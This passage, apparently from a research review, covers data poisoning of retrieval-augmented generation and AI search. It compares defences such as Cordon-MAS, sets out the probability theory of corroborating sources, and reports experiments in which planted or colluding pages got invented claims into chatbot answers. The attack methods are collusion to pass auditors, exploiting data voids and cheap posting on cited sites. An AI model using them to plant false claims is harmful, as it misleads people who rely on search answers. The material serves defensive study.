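Varied tampering did less damage than PoisonedRAG when there was no defence, but more with each of the three defences. On a set of medical notes, it also raised the average reliability of malicious sources in SecureCollaRAG from 0.018 under PoisonedRAG to 0.287, and lowered that of honest sources from 0.885 to 0.818. The gap was still wide enough to tell the two groups apart.

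Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack, including mistakes the model would have made anyway, so these rates can't be compared with those for targeted attacks. Their network also seems to have had an advantage, because they trained it on 80% of the poisoned data, which they had created using varied tampering.

The mathematical guarantee covers a malicious minority whose members act independently, so it excludes sources that coordinate their claims. It also assumes that malicious and honest documents form separate clusters, based on a plot of documents from PoisonedRAG. In the plot of varied tampering, the two kinds are mixed together. The guarantee therefore offers little assurance against an attack designed to defeat it.

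### Cordon-MAS

Cordon-MAS, the defence by Yu and colleagues, compares claims instead of whole documents. It splits the work between four components, each of which uses a language model:

1. The extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns relevant statements into short claim cards. Each card records a subject, a relation, an object and the source document. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes (Coltsfoot, supports, sleep).
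2. The auditor gives each card a risk score and rejects the riskiest.
3. The gate decides whether the approved cards are sufficient to answer the question, insufficient or in conflict.
4. The synthesiser writes the answer from the approved cards and never sees the original documents.

Having one component extract factual claims from documents and another write the answer keeps persuasive wording away from the second component. An invented endorsement or a hidden instruction can then affect the answer only if it is passed on as a factual claim.

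The auditor uses two numbers. The support score *S* is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with this one. The influence *I* measures how much the answer changes if the system leaves the claim out. The risk is

*R* = *I* × (1 − *S*)

The auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65, approves those at or below 0.45 and holds back the rest. A planted claim that no other document supports has *S* = 0. If it changes the answer a lot, with *I* = 0.8, its risk is 0.8 and the auditor rejects it. A true claim that appears in only one document and changes the answer as much gets the same score.

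Collusion lowers both factors. In the tax example, each of the four planted claims agrees with three of the nine others, so *S* = 0.33. Leaving out one of them hardly changes the answer, because the other three remain. If this reduces *I* to 0.2, the risk is 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13, and the auditor approves a false claim that it would have rejected if it had been planted alone.

The agreement rule can also match claims that give different numbers. Two claims agree if their subjects and relations match and their objects have a word overlap above 0.5. The objects "$15,500 for single filers" and "$15,000 for single filers" share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. If the extractor worded the cards this way, the honest claims would count as support for the false one.

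### Results on ordinary poison

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS with DeepSeek-Chat on up to 50 questions from each of five question sets. On average, the attack succeeded on 27.5% of questions without a defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% (five of 241) with Cordon-MAS. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, and human assessors agreed with it in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

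The auditor accounts for only part of this result. The extractor produced claims from just 28% of the planted documents, so most of them never reached the audit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a better extractor might let more poison through. The auditor rejected 86% of the false claims that did reach it. Its prompt also has a slot for "clean reference claims", and the paper does not explain where these come from. If the researchers supplied claims they knew to be genuine, the auditor had information that it would lack in normal use.

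Even when there was no attack, the cautious system declined to answer 40% of questions, and 60% of those that required facts from several documents. Its answers were more accurate than those of the undefended system, which answered everything. Yu and colleagues estimate that, if refusals count as failures, about 49% of questions got a correct answer with the defence and 53% without it. Refusing more questions in return for more accurate answers may be worthwhile for medical advice, where a confident error can do harm, but irritating for general search.

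They also tested whether prompting could protect the model. On two of the question sets, a prompt asked DeepSeek-Chat to check the documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and say "I don't know" if in doubt. The attack's success rate fell from 34% to 24%. According to the paper, in that 24% of cases the model noted contradictions between the documents but still endorsed the planted claim. Asking it to classify the documents as safe or dangerous first and then ignore the dangerous ones reduced the rate to 10%.

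The model sometimes repeated the false claim even after detecting a contradiction, but exactly how often this happened is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Yu and colleagues report that the prompted model endorsed the false claim on 24% of the poisoned questions and said "I don't know" on 82%, which adds up to 106%. The two groups should not overlap, because the scoring rules count "I don't know" as a rejection.

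### When the planted documents collude

Yu and colleagues then designed three attacks specifically against Cordon-MAS. In claim mimicry, the false claims imitate the form of genuine ones. In judge confusion, the planted documents add contradictory evidence to mislead the gate. In collusion, several planted documents support the same false claim.

| Attack | Passed the audit (%) | Gate judged the question answerable (%) | Passed the whole pipeline (%) |
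|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 70.3 | 82.7 | 63.3 |
| Judge confusion | 57.3 | 68.7 | 32.7 |
| Claim mimicry | 31.5 | 58.0 | 16.7 |

Collusion was by far the most effective. These figures measure how far the false claims got, not how often the final answer endorsed them. Yu and colleagues also report success rates of 8–10% for collusion, but they calculated these by scaling results from ordinary poison instead of judging the answers.

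A separate, more direct test used five planted documents per question, all presenting the false claim as a correction, as CorruptRAG does. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the attack succeeded 62% of the time without a defence and 60% with Cordon-MAS's original auditor, so the defence had almost no effect once the planted documents agreed.

Having the auditor also judge whether each claim was plausible, using what the model had learned in training, reduced the rate to 26%. This check helps with claims that contradict established science, but not with plausible falsehoods such as a $15,500 tax deduction. It could also reject a true but surprising discovery.

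Collusion may also explain why the results varied so much between samples. In a random sample of 50 SciFact questions, attacks succeeded against the original auditor 2.0% of the time. In another random sample of 98 questions, they succeeded 46.9% of the time, or 26.5% with the plausibility check. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the second sample, in which the retriever returned more planted documents and more of them agreed with one another. They consider the larger sample more reliable, so 26.5% is a better estimate for SciFact than 2.0%, even though it was measured with the improved auditor.

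The 2.1% average across all five question sets comes from the smaller samples, so it may also be too low, though a larger sample of Natural Questions still gave only 4.0%. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had similarly low rates with Cordon-MAS on the first seed's questions, which suggests that the choice of questions mattered more than the choice of model.

### Why a protected baseline helps

RAGShield stopped every attack in which an insider planted fake corroborating documents, while Cordon-MAS let most colluding claims through. The tests used different attacks and measures, so these results do not show which system is better overall. The difference makes sense, though, because the two systems check new claims against different things.

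In Cordon-MAS, the support for a claim comes from the other retrieved documents. If *m* planted documents make the same false claim and *h* honest ones contradict it, each planted claim has a support score of

*S* = (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *h* − 1)

The attacker can raise the score *S* just by planting more documents. With six honest documents, four planted ones give *S* = 0.33 and seven give 0.50.

RAGShield compares each new document with authoritative documents already in the collection. If the IRS announcement is one of them, planting a hundred pages that give $15,500 doesn't change the announcement, and each page still has to pass a comparison with it.

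RAGShield's protection comes from keeping the attacker away from the baseline documents it uses for comparison, not from detecting collusion. Its contradiction check was crude, and the protection weakened when the baseline already contained poison. If an attacker can write to the baseline, RAGShield has the same weakness as Cordon-MAS.

Yu and colleagues suggest adding such outside evidence to Cordon-MAS, for example publishers' signatures or a verified knowledge base, but have not tested it. An operator could keep the four components and calculate *S* only from documents that outsiders cannot edit. Four planted tax pages would then give each other no support. But a true claim on a subject that no protected document covers would also get a support score of zero, so the system would probably refuse even more questions than it does now.

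## What agreement between documents is worth as evidence

All the corroboration checks described so far give a claim more credit when other documents agree with it. The standard measure of how much credit evidence should add is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless.

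### Independent reports

Suppose a website publishes a certain claim with probability *t* if the claim is true and *f* if it is false. One such report has a likelihood ratio of *t*/*f*. If *n* websites publish it independently, their probabilities multiply:

ratio = (*t*/*f*)^*n*

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, one report multiplies the odds by 9 and five reports multiply them by 59,049. A reader who began at even odds would be 99.998% sure after five reports.

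The French mathematician Condorcet reached a similar conclusion about voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that his theorem applies to voters who each have the same probability of being right, above one half, and who make their mistakes independently. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 voters 98% of the time.

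Independence requires more than a lack of contact between sources. Two reporters who have never met are not independent if both rely on the same IRS press release, because a misprint in it would put the same wrong figure in both articles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as independent just because no voter influenced another.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what a shared source does to the theorem. In their model, the jurors don't observe the crime. They all interpret one body of evidence, which may itself be misleading. Adding jurors corrects individual misreadings of the evidence but can't correct the evidence, so the likelihood ratio of a unanimous guilty vote never exceeds

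*p*₁/(1 − *p*₀)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and *p*₀ is the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. If both are 0.9, the limit is 9. A court that starts at even odds can then never be more than 90% sure of guilt. If it requires 95%, even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot justify a conviction.

The same limit applies to a thousand articles that all rely on one press release. Together they are at most about as reliable as the release. When the shared source misleads most of the people who use it, as the outdated announcement of $15,000 might, adding more articles makes a wrong majority more likely.

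### Followers, copies and rumours

Philosophers have asked the same question about expert opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from four people who all picked it up uncritically. He argued that the additional voices add nothing in either case. For two sources X and Y that make the same claim, the ratio splits into two factors:

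ratio = *P*(X | true)/*P*(X | false) × *P*(Y | X, true)/*P*(Y | X, false)

The second factor is Y's contribution once X has made the claim. If Y blindly repeats X's claims, whether true or false, both probabilities are 1 and so is the factor. The factor is also 1 for a website that repeats only 40% of another site's claims, as long as it repeats true and false ones at the same rate.

If four of five agreeing pages are copies of this kind, the five pages have a ratio of 9 instead of 59,049. Suppose instead that each copying site does some checking, and repeats 80% of true claims but only 40% of false ones. Each copy then doubles the odds, and if the sites check separately, the five pages have a ratio of 9 × 2⁴ = 144. According to Goldman, a second source can add something by reaching the claim through a separate route, such as another experiment, or by critically examining the first source's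 reasons before agreeing. Three independent reports, with a ratio of 729, therefore outweigh a thousand uncritical copies of one report, which still have a ratio of 9.

Some philosophers think Goldman dismissed numbers too quickly. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Jennifer Lackey objects that followers can choose whom to follow. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains Lackey's objection with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is, and so makes her answer a little more credible.

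Barnett accepts that point but defends a version of the principle. On his version, Beth's and Chad's answers count as one if someone who knew Beth's could have predicted Chad's with certainty. He imagines a person who judges the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of others judge it from its walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. When the two methods disagree about a chicken, an onlooker has no reason to side with the millions, because their agreement with one another was certain once the first had judged.

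Lackey's objection fits Goldman's formula. A follower who chooses sources well is more likely to repeat a claim when it is true, so the second factor is greater than 1. In practice, it is hard to tell which followers choose well. An edited newspaper that cites a page may have vetted it, and a site that republishes everything it finds has not, but a retriever returns both as passages that agree.

An operator cannot determine what agreement is worth as evidence just by measuring how often sources agree. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) examined a supposed proof that agreement between more independent experts is always more reliable. He found that the proof assumed the more and less independent groups were equally likely to agree on a true claim, so all of the less independent group's additional agreement was on false claims. If the two groups are instead equally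 likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses.

For example, suppose two sources each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If they are independent, both accept a true claim 64% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, so their joint acceptance is 16 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If they share some mistakes and both accept 10% of false claims, that ratio falls to 6.4. If instead they overlap more on true claims, both accepting 75% of them but still only 4% of false ones, it rises to about 19. Both dependent pairs agree more often than the independent pair, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether dependence has made their agreement stronger or weaker evidence. Copy detection avoids this problem by looking for shared errors, but it needs a long record of answers.

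### A nickname that confirmed itself

In circular reporting, a source's claim seems to be confirmed by other sources that took it from the first. *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (Eric Randall, New Yorker, 2014) describes a well-documented case. In July 2008, a student named Dylan Breves edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made up the name after he and his brother mistook some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil.

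The name then appeared on hundreds of websites, in the Independent and the Daily Mail, and in a book from a university press. Wikipedia eventually cited a 2010 article in the Telegraph as its source for the name. Randall found no online mention of the name from before the edit.

A corroboration check would have found several established publishers in agreement, and most of them would have passed an authority check. No publisher needed to be dishonest, and nobody planted more than one sentence. An operator could have discovered the problem only by tracing the name back to its first appearance, and the articles' dates were more useful for this than their number. Unlike a nickname, which becomes genuine once enough people use it, a tax figure doesn't become correct through repetition.

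### Agreement as evidence about the witnesses

Agreement can also change how far one should trust the sources. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) gives an example in which witnesses, all assumed to be equally prone to lying, report the colours of balls drawn from a box. After two report white and a third reports black, the probability of having told the truth is 83% for each of the first two and 76% for the third. The probabilities differ only because the first two witnesses agree. Truth discovery methods such as RA-RAG use the same effect over many questions.

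In one model from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), a witness is either reliable or gives answers unrelated to the truth, and nobody knows which. Agreement on an unlikely answer is then especially convincing, because unreliable witnesses would rarely both give it by chance. Suppose each of two sources has a 50% chance of being always right and otherwise picks an answer at random. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 if there are two possible answers and 10,201 if there are 100.

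This works only if unreliable sources choose their answers separately. If one person wrote both reports in 5% of the cases where the claim is false, the ratio drops to about 5.1, whether there are two possible answers or 100. Two pages seem unlikely to both give exactly $15,500 by mistake, but an attacker can easily put that figure on both.

Bovens and Hartmann also proved that a set of reports that fits together better isn't always more likely to be true, however coherence is measured, even when all the witnesses are equally reliable. The witnesses' level of reliability can affect which of two sets is more probable, so a system can't work out the probability of a claim just from how well the documents fit together.

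### The ceiling

The chance of planting can be added to the original formula. If the claim is false, a set of *n* agreeing reports can arise in two ways. With probability *q*, someone has planted all of them. Otherwise, *n* websites have made the same error independently, with probability *f*^*n*. The ratio becomes

ratio = *t*^*n* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*^*n*)

The top of this fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least *q*, so the ratio never exceeds 1/*q*. The table shows the effect on five agreeing reports, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 as before.

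| Chance of planting, *q* | Ceiling, 1/*q* | Ratio for five reports | Probability of truth, from even odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 59,049 | 99.998 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 585 | 99.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 59 | 98.3 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 11.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 54.1 |

A 5% chance that an attacker planted all five reports reduces their value as evidence by a factor of about 5,000. More reports can't restore that value, because they only make independent error less likely. The chance that all five are independently wrong is already one in 100,000, so almost all the remaining doubt is about planting. A sixth report doesn't reduce that doubt if the attacker would have planted it too.

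Beyond a certain number of reports, more agreement lowers the ratio. At *q* = 0.05, the ratio peaks at 14.3 with three reports and falls to 7.0 with ten. If the claim is true and ten websites each have a 90% chance of reporting it, all ten will do so only 35% of the time, whereas an attacker can make all ten agree.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that adding more unanimous witnesses to a police line-up can reduce confidence that the suspect is guilty. In the experimental data they used, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, by the researchers' estimate, an innocent one 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups were so badly run that witnesses chose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. When guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, confidence in guilt peaked below 95%, with three unanimous witnesses.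 They point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit.

Using that rule to filter retrieved documents would be a mistake. Honest pages about a tax deduction often give the same figure because they all took it from the IRS, so unanimity is much more common among true claims than the formula assumes. CoordGuard's results showed that a filter that deletes documents for agreeing removes many honest ones.

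The value of *q* varies from question to question because attackers choose their targets. More people could gain from false claims about an investment, a medicine or a candidate for office than from a wrong date for a minor medieval battle. Suppose that one false claim in 1,000 has planted support on average, but all of that support is on the 2% of questions most worth manipulating. On those questions, *q* is 0.05, and the ceiling falls from 1,000 to 20. An operator who estimated *q* from ordinary questions would therefore overrate agreement on the questions that attackers target. *q* is also likely to be higher on obscure subjects, where attackers compete with fewer honest pages.

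In the formula, *q* is the same for any number of documents, which is realistic if an attacker can write a tenth page as easily as a second. If each additional page takes the attacker much effort, *q* falls as *n* grows, and agreement among more sources is better evidence.

### The price of an identity

How hard it is to fake agreement between sources depends on how easily one person can pose as many. Douceur analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that don't know each other store copies of one another's files. Keeping copies on five computers gives little protection if the same person runs all five. Douceur showed that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a network can limit false ones only under conditions that a large network can't realistically meet.

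One way to test whether two participants are distinct is to ask them for something that a single participant couldn't provide, such as the solutions to two hard computational puzzles within a short time. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, an attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of identities.
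- If accepted participants can vouch for new ones, an attacker who controls enough of them can vouch for any number of others.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can gain several identities. With 100 honest participants and a rule that ten must vouch for a newcomer, one attacker can gain ten.

The third limit applies to any system that trusts a website because other trusted websites link to it. If five links are enough, an attacker who buys five trusted domains can get as many new sites trusted as they like. The authorities that assign web addresses ensure that each domain has only one owner, but they don't limit how many domains an owner can have.

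*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, and that it needs an authority to make sure everyone gets exactly one identity. A digital signature alone doesn't guarantee this, because one person can hold many keys.

### When forgeries match genuine documents

An operator might hope that a sufficiently capable detector could recognise forged agreement from the documents. There is a mathematical limit to this. Let *G* be the probability distribution of genuine document sets, meaning how often each possible set would occur, and let *F* be the distribution of forged ones. The total variation distance between them is

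TV(*F*, *G*) = max |*F*(*A*) − *G*(*A*)|

where the maximum is over every possible collection *A* of document sets. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Any test amounts to choosing a collection *A* of document sets to flag. Its detection rate is then *F*(*A*) and its false-positive rate is *G*(*A*), so

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*F*, *G*)

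If half the document sets are forged, the best possible test classifies a set correctly with probability ½ + ½ TV(*F*, *G*). At a total variation distance of 0.2, it is correct 60% of the time, and a test that flags 5% of genuine sets can catch at most 25% of forged ones. At a distance of 0, every test flags both kinds equally often and does no better than chance. These limits apply to any test that uses only the documents, including one run by a language model far more capable than the attacker's.

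The forgeries tested have not reached this limit, since the filters in earlier sections caught many planted groups. Attackers usually can't delete honest documents, so a retrieved set may contain contradictions that a wholly genuine set would lack. Forgeries come closest to the limit when few honest pages exist or when those pages already disagree. The limit also assumes that the detector doesn't know the answer. A model that learned the correct tax deduction in training can reject $15,500 no matter how genuine the page looks.

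Only evidence from outside the documents can overcome the limit. Examples include what the model learned in training and a trust anchor, such as the IRS's current page on the deduction.

Costly signals help in a different way, by making a set of agreeing documents more expensive to forge than to produce honestly. An established news site gains its readers and its record through years of ordinary work, while an attacker has to build or buy both. The CU Independent's old domain sold for about $26,000. At that price, five domains would cost about $130,000, which is too much for a prank but perhaps not for an investment fraud.

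Someone can check a claim directly, for instance by phoning the tax office, repeating an experiment or measuring a building's stairs. Reports of such checks are useful only if the attacker could not have written them.

One report that the attacker could not have planted can raise the ratio more than any number of additional documents that the attacker could have planted. With *q* = 0.05, five agreeing pages have a ratio of 11.8. Adding one unplantable report, with the same *t* and *f* as the pages, raises the ratio to 11.8 × 9 = 106, well above the ceiling of 20.

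### Searching online to check false news

People who look for corroboration on the web face the same problem. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments, published in Nature as *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They asked American participants whether popular news articles were true, and encouraged or required some participants to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the main analysis covered those that most of the fact-checkers judged false or misleading.

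The table gives the results of the first four experiments. The last column is the increase in the share of false articles that participants rated as true.

| Experiment | Design | Age of the articles | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers compared with a separate group | Up to 48 hours | 5.7 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | 7.1 |
| 3 | Same people before and after searching | 3–6 months | 6.6 |
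| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles only | Up to 72 hours | 6.7 |

In the first experiment, the increase was from about 30% of ratings to 36%, or 19% in relative terms. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly judged an article false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly judged it true changed to false. The first experiment compared separate groups, so its result can't be explained by any tendency to find an article more believable when evaluating it a second time. Waiting several months for fact-checks to appear made little difference.

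For the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their search results. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned lower-quality information. Because people typed their own queries, this pattern does not prove that the poor results caused the change. Aslett and colleagues suggest that participants had encountered data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little reliable material. Publishers of false stories often use distinctive phrases, so anyone who searches for those phrases finds more of the same. These publishers also reuse one another's stories, which makes one claim look like several reports.

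A search for a false story's own wording may find agreeing pages almost as readily as a search for a true one. If so, *f* is close to *t*, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and each page adds almost no evidence. A retriever that looks for passages similar to a question can have the same weakness when the question repeats a false claim. Searching also made participants more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, which suggests that it made them more inclined to believe whatever the results supported, not simply worse at judging.

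*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The subject alone can't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues also tested false stories about COVID-19. The videos may have made claims that reliable sites had already answered, whereas most of the news articles in Aslett's study were only a day or two old.

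### Reading a corroboration score as a probability

The corroboration scores described earlier can rank claims, but none of them is a probability that a claim is true. The *MIRAGE* defence's score rises without limit as more claims agree. The support score in Cordon-MAS approaches 1 as an attacker plants more documents, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a claim has a 90% chance of being true.

To turn a score into a probability, an operator would need a starting probability for the claim. Five reports with a combined ratio of 11.8 raise a claim from 50% to 92%, but raise a surprising claim that started at 10% only to 57%. The operator would also need values of *t* and *f* that fit the kind of source and question and reflect how the retriever selects pages. The operator would have to count pages that disagree as well. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, an independent site that covers the subject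 and gives a different figure should divide the claim's odds by 9.

The score would then have to count separate origins instead of documents, or give each later document a factor that reflects only the evidence it adds to the earlier ones. When the origin of a page's information is unknown, the cautious choice is a factor close to 1.

An operator could test the result by checking its calibration. About nine in ten of the claims rated at 90% should turn out to be true. But a score that passes this test on ordinary questions can still fail under attack, because an attacker can choose questions and write documents to get a high score for a false claim. The operator would therefore also need a value of *q* for each type of question, which is hard to estimate because the most successful planted claims go undiscovered.

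Without a reliable estimate of *q*, the system could calculate the probability for several values. For five pages that give the same tax deduction, the probability in the table above rises from 54% to 99.8% as *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.001. If the answer depends that heavily on a guess, looking for one source that the attacker could not have written would be better than retrieving another five pages.

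## Planted pages in live AI search

Some questions are about subjects that no trustworthy source has covered. Suppose a taxpayer hears about a made-up "quiet-street deduction" and asks an AI search tool how to claim it. The IRS has no page denying that the deduction exists, because nobody there has heard of it, so an attacker's page may be the only one that matches the question.

If a planted page describes a made-up tax deduction and no other page mentions it, the topic is a data void in its most extreme form. A contradiction check has nothing useful to compare the page with. Even if it uses the IRS's list of real deductions, a good natural language inference (NLI) model should return a neutral verdict, because the list doesn't mention the made-up one. An authority check can give the page a low score, but that changes little when no other page competes with it. A majority vote returns the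 only answer it finds. To stop the page, a system would need a rule against answering from a single untrusted source.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd described for ordinary search engines in 2019. One opens just after a news event, before reliable reports appear. The others form around newly coined terms, terms that have fallen out of use, unusual names for familiar things, and loaded questions that reputable publishers don't address. A void can depend on a question's wording as much as its subject. The web has plenty of good material on two-factor authentication, but a user who asks about "dual-proof login" may not reach it.

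### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one web page could determine AI answers on a topic with little other information. He described the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an imaginary contest in South Dakota, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not accept it as fact, according to Germain's BBC article, as quoted by Search Engine Journal.

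Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data showed no search interest in Germain's subject, so his page had hardly any competition. He also wrote a page about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two of them as real.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival page that put her first in a later contest, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article had repeated the claim, even though it said the claim was false, and because several blogs had written about it too. This is a guess about one case, but if it is right, the debunking strengthened the false claim. A system that looks only for pages on the same subject could make this mistake, while an NLI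 model should classify a denial as a contradiction.

### One planted page per question

In a larger test, Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which produced 504 answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the page's content or linked to it, which happened in 156 answers (31%).

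The site that hosted the page made the biggest difference. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Where the page appeared | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | ChatGPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 78.3 | 38.3 | 51.7 |
| New site, submitted to Google's index | 14.3 | 42.9 | 30.2 |
| New site, not submitted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last row probably occurred because the search failed to find the pages, not because a defence worked. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, so it would not cite a page that the search missed.

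The 31% also includes answers that mentioned the planted claim but cast doubt on it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a page, 40 contained a warning, for example that the information was unconfirmed. The other 109 expressed no doubt. They make up 22% of all answers, a figure closer to what an attack success rate should measure.

Sceptical questions made a warning more likely but did little to keep planted pages out of answers. Among answers that used or cited a planted page, 41% contained a warning when the user sounded sceptical, compared with 16% when the user was neutral. Repeating more of the false story in the question also made results worse. When Guerra and colleagues added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, ChatGPT's rate rose from 29% to 39%.

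False claims succeeded most often when they were attached to recent events and least often when the question was conspiratorial, such as why governments were using 5G towers to move people to the countryside. Guerra and colleagues suggest this is because search tools favour recent pages and treat loaded questions with caution, but they did not test either explanation.

They also varied the pages' style. Most contained statistics, citations and technical terms, while ten had none of these. This made no detectable difference to the pages' success. The results rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect. Authoritative wording seemed to help the AuthChain attack, but its documents had to compete with genuine passages. In a data void, a planted page has little to compete with, so it may not need to look authoritative.

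### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker posts on sites that AI search tools already cite. In March 2026, they asked ten tools, four from the English-language web and six from China, 120 questions and recorded the sources each tool cited. Between six and ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

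In April, the researchers posted articles on nine such sites about an imaginary engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an imaginary keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained invented names and figures, so the researchers could tell when an answer had drawn on it. They asked every tool about each topic daily for a week. The percentages in the table are based on answers from the day a tool first cited a post.

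| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers linking to a post (%) | Answers with a planted detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary engineering method | 8 of 10 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| Imaginary keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 4.7 |

These percentages leave out the days before a tool found the posts, and tools that never found them. Over the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers linked to a post, and 129 of those 176 were about the engineering method.

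All four English-language tools cited the method. Once it had found the posts, Grok linked to one in 94% of its answers, compared with 45% for Google AI, 37% for Perplexity and 35% for ChatGPT. Planted details were rarer, appearing in about half of Grok's answers, only two each from Google AI and ChatGPT, and none from Perplexity. A link to a planted page therefore doesn't mean that the answer endorses the page's claims. Repeating a planted detail doesn't prove endorsement either, because Liu and colleagues did not judge whether the answers endorsed the details they repeated.

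The weak result for programmers is easy to explain because many people had already written about that question. The keyboard result is harder to explain because the keyboard, like the engineering method, was made up. The likely reason is that pages about real keyboards could help answer the questions, which were about suitability, comparisons with other products and whether to buy. Liu and colleagues caution that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so their test can't separate these causes.

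A follow-up supports the idea that planted pages are more likely to influence answers when their subject is invented. The researchers made up ten more subjects, including a television show, a snack shop and a bookstore, and published three posts on each. Within a week, nine of the ten had at least one answer that linked to a post or contained a planted detail. Across all ten, 32% of answers linked to a post and 29% contained a planted detail. The exception was a storage box whose name the tools seem to have misread as something else.

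### Why the site mattered more than the number of posts

Liu and colleagues also wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations. They posted one article in each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. In every pair, the first link or planted detail to appear came from the often-cited site. The most successful of the other sites appeared only after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site had produced no citation after a week.

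Putting more posts on the same often-cited site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one post received 24 citations across the ten tools, and a topic with 20 posts received 128. Each post count was tested with a different invented topic, so differences between the topics may explain some of the increase.

Germain's success with a personal website seems to conflict with the failure of the self-hosted site. The sites' ages may explain the difference, since established sites also did best overall in the test by Guerra and colleagues. Competition from genuine pages may matter too, because real travel destinations have at least some.

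Posting on a trusted site from an established account can be very cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an imaginary medical-imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the firm had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts with a history of posts on unrelated commercial subjects. An hour later, the Chinese tool Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The posts cost about a dollar each, far less than an established domain, and appeared on sites that Doubao already cited. This was a single purchase, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

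Planted misinformation can also seem authoritative because it appears in a scientific paper. In 2024, a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye-related skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies about it to a preprint server, a site where scientists share papers before peer review. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that within weeks, chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the disease as real. The studies mentioned Star Trek and The Simpsons, which should have alerted any careful reader.

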